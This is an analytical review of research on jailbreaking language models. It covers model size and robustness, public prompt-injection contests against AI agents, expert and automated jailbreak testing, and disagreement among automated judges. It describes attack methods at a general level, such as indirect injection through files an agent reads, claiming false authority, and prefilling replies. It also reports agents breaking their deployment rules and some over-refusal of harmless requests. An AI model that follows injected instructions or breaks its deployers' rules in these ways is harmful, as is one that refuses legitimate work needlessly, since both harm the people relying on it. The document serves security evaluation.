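The larger model looks far more robust than the smaller one against weak attackers, but hardly more robust against strong ones. Against equally capable attackers, the larger model is easier to break. The newer Llama models show the same pattern. Attackers as capable as the target have a predicted success rate of 18% at 1 billion parameters and 82% at 70 billion. These results come from fitted curves, some of which fit loosely, but they still show that the measured effect of model size can be strong or almost absent, depending on the attacker.

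### Why other comparisons of size disagree

The choice of attacker may explain some of the disagreement among more recent studies. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, placed 400 harmful requests inside published jailbreak texts, which did not adapt to the target's replies. Like a weak attacker, these texts worked much better on small models. Their success rate fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 12.6% at 72 billion in the Qwen2.5 family, and from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion in the Llama family.

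Model size was a poor predictor of attack success across families, however. The jailbreak texts worked 41% of the time on Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters, more than twice the rate for the largest Llama. The trend within families may also have a cause other than size, because Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through online services.

*JailBound* (2026) used a search to improve its attack prompts, and vulnerability no longer changed steadily with model size. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families, the models with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively were easier to break than both smaller and larger ones. The two studies' different results for Qwen2.5 fit the idea that size protects mainly against weak attacks, but the studies differed in too many other ways to test that idea.

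Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and concluded that size did not significantly predict robustness. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64 (p = 0.12), a fairly strong tendency for attacks to succeed less often on larger models. With only seven models, however, the correlation would have to reach about −0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study cannot establish an effect of size or rule one out.

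The way replies were judged also makes the results less certain. The main judge counted partial answers as successes, and only 2.6% of all replies gave fully usable harmful content. By its count, Mistral-7B was the most vulnerable model, with a success rate of 62%. A simpler judge that looked for refusal phrases ranked Llama-3.1-8B as the most vulnerable, partly because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. The main judge was also one of the seven models. The researchers had not yet validated it against human labels, and in a preliminary check, a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm.

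In another comparison, larger models were easier to attack. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on the outputs of a much larger model. The success rate of an attack guided by the target's internal calculations rose from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. The rise was uneven, with a rate of only 36% at 14 billion.

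The DeepSeek models answered between 34% and 42% of harmful requests without any attack, so they had little refusal behavior for greater size to strengthen. The smallest may also have failed some tests because it could not write a competent answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered only 9.7% of the requests without an attack, and it resisted most attacks better than the DeepSeek models did. Wu and colleagues plausibly credit its RLHF and refusal training, but the two companies' models differ in many other ways. When another language model searched for effective prompts, GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse than the largest DeepSeek model, answering 57.7% of requests compared with 52.8%.

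Where an attack is inserted can even reverse the effect of model size. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each model a harmless question, then inserted a harmful one, with a short jailbreak, into its reasoning. In all three model families they tested, the smallest model gave the fewest harmful answers.

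The researchers had already seen larger models struggle with harmless distractions. Larger models were better at judging whether a passage was relevant to the question, but they were also more likely to continue an irrelevant passage when its opening was placed in their reasoning. In one of the three families, DeepSeek's distilled models, the researchers also put nearly the same jailbreak in the user's message, and the larger models resisted it better. Chat users can't normally edit a model's reasoning, but an agent that reads web pages while it reasons may take in an attacker's text.

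### Size, capability and effort

Of the possible sources of robustness, parameter count has the weakest evidence. Before adversarial training, Howe and colleagues' larger classifiers were not reliably more robust than their smaller ones, and among DeepSeek's lightly protected models, the larger ones often had higher attack success rates. The clearest benefit of size is that a larger model can learn more from the same safety examples.

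How much a model's general capability protects it depends on the attacker. A capable model has an advantage against a fixed set of jailbreak texts or a weaker attacking model, but could lose that advantage against an equally strong attacker. This would help explain why the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between capability and robustness in a public competition, where people could keep improving their attacks.

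The most consistent finding is that effort matters, for both attackers and defenders. Attacks on Howe and colleagues' classifiers grew steadily stronger with more computing power and steadily weaker with more adversarial training. Safety training can also outweigh a large difference in size. For the strong attacker in the table above, Panfilov and colleagues' fitted success rate is about 12% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 94% against a Qwen2.5 model ten times its size. Some of that protection had a drawback, since Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests.

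## Public red-teaming competitions

Attack programs test every model with the same effort, but only with the kinds of attack their designers included. Public competitions use human attackers again, and more of them than Anthropic hired in 2022. Contestants also have more reason to succeed, because they win prizes mainly for breaking the model, whereas Anthropic paid its workers for each set of conversations whether or not they broke it.

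Gray Swan has held 19 public red-teaming contests on its Arena website since September 2024. According to Gray Swan (2024), the first drew 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts to break 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, recalls that clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

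### How a contest works

Anyone can enter a public red-teaming competition. Contestants pick a model and a task, write an attack, see the reply at once and try again. They see code names instead of the models' real names, so they can't choose targets by reputation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which each person saw a different set of random names, and the first name alphabetically was selected by default. Most models in that contest had between 130 and 160 attackers.

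Contestants learn from one another, but probably more between contests than during them. The rules of Gray Swan's *proving ground*, one of the Arena's events, let contestants write attacks with AI tools but forbid sharing a working jailbreak until 30 days after the event. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. Four of the groups each came from a single person, so contestants seem mostly to have reused their own discoveries.

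### Breaking a rule instead of answering a harmful question

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Contestants attacked 22 language models acting as agents with simulated tools, in 44 scenarios. They used prompt injection to make the agents break the rules they were deployed under. Some attacks were indirect, with the instructions hidden in something the agent read, such as a log file. Zou and colleagues also count direct attacks as prompt injection. In these, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat.

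One agent in the contest was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its instructions allowed it to look up only the current user's record, and the attacker had to obtain someone else's. Another agent sold medicines and had to keep insulin at or below $35 a vial, while the attacker tried to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. Reading out a medical record and selling insulin are ordinary tasks that become violations because of who is asking or what the deploying company has ruled out.

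A model trained to recognise harmful requests may therefore do badly here. It has to keep track of whose instructions count and follow a rule it may not have seen before. Models could learn almost nothing about this from the comparisons Anthropic collected in 2022, because workers judged whether a reply was harmful in itself. Some of the scenarios involved requests that a chatbot should refuse in any setting, such as for malicious code or scams, so the contest tested both abilities without fully separating them.

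### Results of the 2025 contest

Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000, or 3.5%, succeeded. Contestants broke every model repeatedly in every scenario. Zou and colleagues also report the success rate per user session, which averaged 12.7%. Indirect injections, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. This may be because an agent can treat a suspicious user with caution but has to read emails and web pages to do its job.

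The best attackers did much better than average. Gray Swan (2025) lists five contestants who tied for first place with 924 different breaks each. Since 44 scenarios on 21 models make 924 combinations, they had probably broken every combination available to them and were separated only by speed.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models came close to 100%, and after 10 to 100 attacks nearly all of them had broken their rules in nearly every scenario. These figures apply to an attacker who already has proven attacks, some of them developed on the model being tested, and a newcomer would usually need more attempts. But the attacks also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's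 o4-mini, which were not in the contest, so a developer can't assume that a new model is safe just because nobody has attacked it yet.

*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred to other models, depending on the model. Attacks found on robust models transferred best. Dziemian and colleagues saw the same pattern a year later. The 44 attacks in their test set that had broken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. They suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit weaknesses common to all models that follow instructions. Selection would also produce some of this pattern, because only strong attacks break robust models. Either way, practising on a weak model seems poor preparation for attacking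 the strongest ones.

### Size, capability and reasoning

Zou and colleagues found limited correlation between a model's robustness and its size, its capability or the computing power it spends on reasoning. Gray Swan's results for individual models include four pairs that illustrate this. The percentages are successes per attempt:

| What increases | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters: 6.49% | Llama 3.1 with 405 billion: 5.89% |
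| Size and capability | GPT-4o: 2.41% | GPT-4.5: 2.58% |
| Reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off: 1.61% | Reasoning on: 1.47% |
| Reasoning | o3-mini, standard setting: 4.23% | High setting: 4.75% |

None of these increases came with a relative change of more than about 12% in the success rate, and in two cases the rate was higher. By contrast, the rate varied more than fourfold across all 22 models. The pairs do not isolate each factor, because the smaller Llama model is also newer and GPT-4.5 differs from GPT-4o in more than size. Still, they make it unlikely that any of the three factors had a large effect on its own.

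In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on attacks at the UK AI Security Institute, showed a chart comparing results from a contest the institute had run with Gray Swan to models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, though the trend was mild.

Davies and the paper describe a trend in the same direction. Zou and colleagues acknowledge a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success, which means that more capable models tend to be more robust. They call the trend limited because models of similar capability can differ greatly in robustness. Davies calls the changes undramatic because they are small compared with the rise from ten minutes to seven hours in the time that expert attackers needed.

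Both descriptions are consistent with the numbers. The R² of 0.097 in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, so a model one standard deviation above average in capability would be expected to be about a third of a standard deviation above average in robustness. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of the same strength, −0.31, between capability and attack success among 13 models, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability could protect models a good deal or not at all.

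Even a firm trend would not establish its cause, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on protecting them. Davies plausibly credits the large improvements to targeted investment in classifiers and extra training, but the chart does not measure investment. Comparing models from one company partly avoids this problem. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Anthropic's 2022 study also found its trend within one family of models, and it too compared only three sizes. The pattern does not hold between companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

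That contest ran with the companies' outside filters switched off at the organisers' request, so its results are better evidence about training than those of most product tests. The attackers also had a harder task than in 2025, because in nearly every scenario the agent's final reply had to hide what it had done. The 464 contestants still successfully attacked all 13 models.

### Results from November 2026

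Gray Swan's newest contest ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and included 24 models. Attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and on 11.4% against the easiest, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The lowest rate in 2025 was 1.47%, but the two years can't be compared directly because the scenarios and attackers have changed, and possibly the unit of counting as well. Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts every user message as an attempt, whereas the 2025 figures are per chat. If a contestant needs five messages to break a model, the success rate is 20% per message and 100% per chat.

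The tracker's front page also reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, with 157,308 breaks, or 2.8%. The page gives no contest or period for these totals. The count of 26 matches neither the 24 models in the November contest nor the 147 that Gray Swan has tested in the Arena overall, so 2.8% should not be read as November's average.

The tracker tests harmful questions separately from deployment rules, with one benchmark on chemical weapons and another on biological weapons, each covering 54 models. On the biological benchmark, a single jailbreak attempt has a 2.9% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The rates were slightly lower for all three on the chemical benchmark, at 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests from the public contests, so results like these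 can depend partly on who enters and what they think of trying.

### What a low success rate means over many attempts

For the three rates from the tracker, the formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives these chances of at least one break:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
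| 11.4% | 70% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

At a success rate of 2.8% per attempt, someone who sends 50 messages would probably break the model. At 0.3%, they would need about 231 attempts for an even chance, which a determined person could make in an evening.

Real attempts are not independent, probably mainly because people differ in skill. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people in the tracker's totals ever broke a model. Suppose a quarter of attackers succeed on 11.2% of attempts and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 2.8%, but a randomly chosen attacker has only a 25% chance of breaking the model within 50 attempts, not the 76% given by the simple formula. One of the skilled attackers would have a 91% chance within 20 attempts. The formula therefore overestimates the risk from the general public and underestimates the risk from the people a developer most needs to stop.

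Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of 37 scenarios, and 0.5% succeeded. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, they would have broken the model in about 30 of them, but they broke it in 13.

Attackers can also learn from a refusal what to change, and they can reuse a successful attack with a few words altered, so successes tend to come in runs. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from their data but not close variants. For several models, breaks began to accumulate faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a reusable attack. Over the whole contest, however, breaks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so contestants neither ran out of working attacks nor became steadily better.

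Chance also affects whether an attack succeeds, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker may therefore succeed by resending a failed message unchanged, which is the situation the formula describes best.

### Who attacks, who judges and who pays

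People choose whether to enter these contests, so entrants may not be representative of chatbot users or criminals. The mix of entrants may also be changing. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but only because Gray Swan worked to maintain it. A falling success rate could mean that models have improved or that some of the best attackers have lost interest.

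The 2025 contest paid $171,800 to 161 people, with awards for the number of breaks, for speed and for being first to break a particular model in a particular scenario. These awards encourage contestants to collect many different breaks and to move on from a target that is hard to break, whereas a thief who wants one company's data has reason to keep attacking the same target. Someone with a valuable new attack also has little reason to submit it unless the prize is large enough, because the sponsors will receive it and try to block it. In October 2026, Gray Swan offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

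In other ways, contestants have it easier than real attackers. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, they could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The researchers therefore treat the attack success rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single injection. That seems right for the typical attacker, but a better-funded group could still find methods that the contestants missed.

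Mistakes in judging matter more as success rates fall. If a judge wrongly accepts one failed attack in 500, a model that nobody breaks will have a measured success rate of 0.2%, which is two thirds of the figure for GPT-6.1 Terra. In 2025, AI systems made the first decision and experts at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals. Contestants have good reason to appeal when their attack is rejected but none when it is wrongly accepted, so appeals would mostly correct wrongful rejections. Zou and colleagues applied a stricter automated judge before choosing attacks for their benchmark, but the contest's success rates come from the original decisions.

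Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells security services and tests unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also ranks these companies' products in public, and they have helped pay for its prizes. Alarming results could help Gray Swan sell its services, but it might hesitate to embarrass customers it depends on. In 2025 it withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at their developers' request. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for outside evaluators working inside AI companies to have no other significant commercial business with them. The letter does not cover public contests, but Gray Swan would not meet its standard if it did.

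Government involvement partly offsets this. The UK institute helped pay for the 2025 contest and reviewed its appeals, and both it and its American counterpart received the full data from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Other researchers can download the test environments and 95 of the successful attacks. All 95 were against Qwen and none worked on any closed model, so these researchers cannot check the rates reported for the strongest systems.

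## Outside testing of released models

Public contests involve thousands of people but give little idea of how hard each person worked. Other outside testers track their effort, and most test whole products, including filters and monitors. Their results can look contradictory. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's automated toolkit, but other testers got harmful help from both models in 2026.

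### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute attacked two systems released six months apart, seeking help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The attack on the earlier system took 10 minutes and succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests, while the attack on the later one took over seven hours and succeeded on 89%. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release from December 2025, calls the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

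That multiple is a rough estimate, because it compares only one attack on each system. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". If an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of work, search times follow an exponential distribution. Under that assumption, if the two systems were equally secure, the later one would take at least 40 times as long in only about one in 41 comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio of average times would run from about 2 to 760.

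The institute's testers also know more than a criminal would. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given them internal policy guidance on biological misuse, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to get past the safeguards, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

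Progress has also been uneven. The institute and Davies give these approximate times for finding a universal jailbreak:

| What differs | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for the same type of request | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Type of request, for the same model | Not biological: 10 minutes | Biological: 5 hours |
| Access to the model's weights | Open: 20 minutes | Closed: 5 hours |

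Because the comparison between types of request uses the same model, the model's size and general ability cannot explain why biological requests took 30 times as long. The institute points out that some monitors cover only one subject, and that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without turning away honest users. Even a well-defended subject can have gaps, and the institute found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

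Open-weight models are hard to protect because users can easily remove the trained refusals and the monitors, and the developer can't fix downloaded copies when someone discovers a new attack.

### Later results from the institute

In 2026 the institute's published results were mostly about hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its protections several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that jailbreaking OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, and describes testers using a custom algorithm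 to send thousands of automated prompts to another system until it complied.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute tested the model in several rounds, and that OpenAI tried to fix what the testers found after each one. The testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to block each reported attack before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

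These times are for a different subject, so they don't continue the series from 10 minutes to seven hours. Six hours for hacking could be a large improvement on the 10 minutes that requests outside biology took in 2025, but the institute does not say what kind of request took 10 minutes. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert's working hours no longer measure all the effort in an attack that uses such tools.

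A defence that holds for only a few hours against an expert can still be useful. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay cheap, widespread access to dangerous abilities, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. The delay is limited because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly and not every later developer will safeguard their models.

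### What a cheap attack can do

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses an automated toolkit instead of an expert, so every model faces the same attacker. FAR.AI's staff broke known jailbreaks into components, which the toolkit recombined into new attacks, sending several hundred thousand prompts to four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack on Grok that covered only hacking cost $24. Some of the working components were on public forums, where FAR.AI says anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

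FAR.AI's leaderboard is a good test of whether a developer has dealt with known attack methods, but a weaker test of defences against new ones. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as a floor and says that it deliberately held some attacks back. The organisation also concludes that public safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach, because an attacker who fails against one model can try another.

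Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested one such model for FAR.AI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. Under three simple kinds of attack, it complied with 98% to 100% of them in every subject:

| Kind of attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
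| Reusing a public jailbreak | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Claiming false authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Planting text at the start of the model's reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

This model would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made up only of direct requests. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so its answers complied in substance as well as tone.

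The public jailbreak had circulated on social media as an attack on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. Struppek and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek had not fixed a known weakness. They attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have screened for the jailbreak text. The other two attacks require settings that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, such as control over the start of the reply.

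### An audit of three Anthropic models

FAR.AI looked for one attack that would work on most requests, while Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, built a separate attack for each request. The audit, for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories ranging from insults and copyright infringement to hacking and child exploitation. Open-weight models with their refusals removed wrote the attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

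All three models underwent full testing with two attack methods. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, more persuasively, without seeing the target's response. In the search attack, it writes several versions, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones for up to three rounds. Five AI judges reviewed the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree that a response was harmful.

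| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success by persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success by search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, counting only replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Search, counting only replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst overall. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, so ordinary sampling error is far too small to explain the differences. A single persuasive rewrite worked almost as well on Fable 5.1 as a full search.

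However, Franco also changed the attacker, using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B against the two older models and the newer Qwen3.8-27B against Fable 5.1, so the newest model may have faced a stronger attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both methods about equally, whereas persuasion gained far more than search. To support this, Franco describes the search rates for the two Fable models as identical once empty replies are excluded, but the audit's own results give 9.7% and 12.1%.

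The assumption is also questionable. A persuasion attack may depend more on how well the attacking model writes, because it gets only one attempt, while a search can make up for weak writing by trying again. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco has not done so. The audit treats the direction of the change as better supported than its size, which seems right.

Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on at least one subject. Searches for harmful content involving children succeeded 5.5% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 10.2% against Fable 5, and a stronger attacker would not produce such an improvement. Each model was also weakest on a different subject. With both methods combined, attempts succeeded most often on phishing or ransomware against Opus 4.8 (26.7%), misinformation against Fable 5 (21.7%), and psychological manipulation against Fable 5.1 (45.6%).

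Franco tried older tricks that rely on a fixed disguise, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a standard role-play, about 47,000 times on each of the two older models. They succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Developers have evidently dealt with these well-known methods in the better-defended products. Most of the successful attacks gave a harmful request a plausible context. Roughly half of the successful searches on the Fable models needed only the first step.

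Fable 5 returned empty replies to almost half of the attempts, which complicates the ranking. When Franco left those out, the search attack succeeded at nearly the same rate against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to search came from declining to engage. But leaving out the empty replies means that the two models are no longer compared on the same requests. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the most dangerous requests, the remaining ones may be milder. An empty reply to a request for ransomware also protects the public. Because the audit used only harmful requests, it cannot show whether Fable 5 returns empty replies just as often to honest users.

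### Why a model can hold in one test and fail in another

Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks but gave 620 harmful responses in the Italian audit. These results are compatible because FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks, while the audit counts every request that the model answers under any tailored attack. A model can therefore fail hundreds of times in the audit without being vulnerable to any one attack that works across a whole subject.

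The tests also cover different harms. FAR.AI concentrates on weapons and hacking, while many of the audit's successful attacks on Fable 5 involved misinformation, insults or bad advice. Both cover hacking, and their results on it agree. Only 0.28% of the audit's hacking attempts on Fable 5 succeeded.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK institute found one in every round. The difference is probably mostly due to the attackers. A model can resist a $14,000 search with FAR.AI's toolkit, which recombined known techniques, and still be broken by a well-informed expert in an afternoon. The institute's experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see both the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and how the classifiers labelled each message. The institute also did its reported testing before launch, and OpenAI then worked on the attacks it had found,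 so FAR.AI may have tested a better-protected version.

The attacker's goal also matters. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious hacking operation takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and finding a new jailbreak for each turn would slow it down and raise its cost. A person who wants one defamatory article needs only one successful reply. The audit's rates are closer to that person's chances, and the institute's times are closer to what an organised group would face.

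### How much depends on the judge

A test of this size needs automated judges, and the Italian audit used five from different companies. They reviewed 6,840 responses that the attack software had marked as possible successes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful, and the other three judges fell between 58% and 66%. The audit required four of the five judges to agree that a response was harmful. Because Gemini rated so few responses harmful, all four of the other judges usually had to agree.

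Franco recalculated the results for every possible rule:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every voting rule, but the order of the other two models depends on how many judges must agree. Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1's rate is three times as high as Opus 4.8's if all five judges must agree. The absolute rates change even more. Opus 4.8's rate under the strictest rule is about an eighth of its rate under the loosest.

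Results under the loosest rule mostly reflect which responses the attack software flagged, since nearly all of them got at least one vote from the panel. Flagging was not consistent across models. In the search attack on Fable 5.1, the attacking model scored its own results, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of the responses it flagged. A different model scored the results for Opus 4.8, and the panel confirmed only 54.4%. The judges saw only flagged responses, so a more selective scorer could have left out some of Fable 5.1's failures.

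In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the program that judged whether an attack had succeeded.

They then applied eight of these automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under one attack. A human annotator counted 4.2% of the Llama 2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama 3 responses as successful. The automated figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge put Llama 2's rate at 4.4% and Llama 3's at 1.9%, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Which model a paper found safer would therefore depend on which of these two judges it used.

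Some of the disagreements came from mistakes, as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates, which some judges counted as harmful and others dismissed as parody. Judges may score whether the model did what was requested or whether the answer could hurt anyone, and these criteria can lead to different verdicts. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. Using one judge's five-point scores, Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes and 1.3% when they counted only the top score.

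All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had marked as successes. When attacks rarely succeed, the measured success rate can therefore depend mostly on disputed cases. All eight judges reported a much higher success rate for a far stronger attack, which disabled the models' refusals directly, than for the weaker one. The human labels came from a single annotator and are not definitive, but they are enough to show which findings are sensitive to the choice of judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's change from refusing everything to answering nearly everything would show up with almost any judge, but a gap of two or three percentage points between Anthropic models might not.

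Long answers are also hard to judge. Franco read a sample of the Fable 5.1 responses that all five judges had called harmful and found that about a fifth began like refusals or warnings. Some of these then supplied what the user had asked for, for example by listing manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A judge that reads only the opening would count them as successful refusals. But nearly the same list might help a victim of abuse, so some of these cases depend on what counts as harm, and careful reading would not settle them.

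### What the trained model contributes

The UK institute credits the improvement in biological safeguards to added layers of protection, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Deliberative alignment trains the model itself to apply written safety rules, so it belongs with RLHF. The classifiers are separate programs that monitor conversations live, and they could stop a harmful answer even if the model's training had failed completely. Companies also look for universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly, which can mean changing either the model or the classifiers. The institute's published times are for whole systems, so it's unclear how much of the extra seven hours came from changes to the model and how much from the classifiers.

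The GPT-5.6 system card most clearly separates the effects of training from those of the protections around the model. In a test using difficult multi-turn jailbreaks, with the outside protections removed, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, although OpenAI treats the results as provisional. Over the same period, OpenAI greatly expanded the outside protections, adding classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer until another check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI says its hacking safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Most of the gain in that generation therefore seems to have come from outside the trained model. Some of it came from greater caution, since OpenAI acknowledges that the new blocks also get in the way of legitimate users.

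OpenAI also followed one attack through successive versions of the safeguards. It was the best universal jailbreak that the company's automated search had found, and OpenAI tested it on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the first version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
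| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

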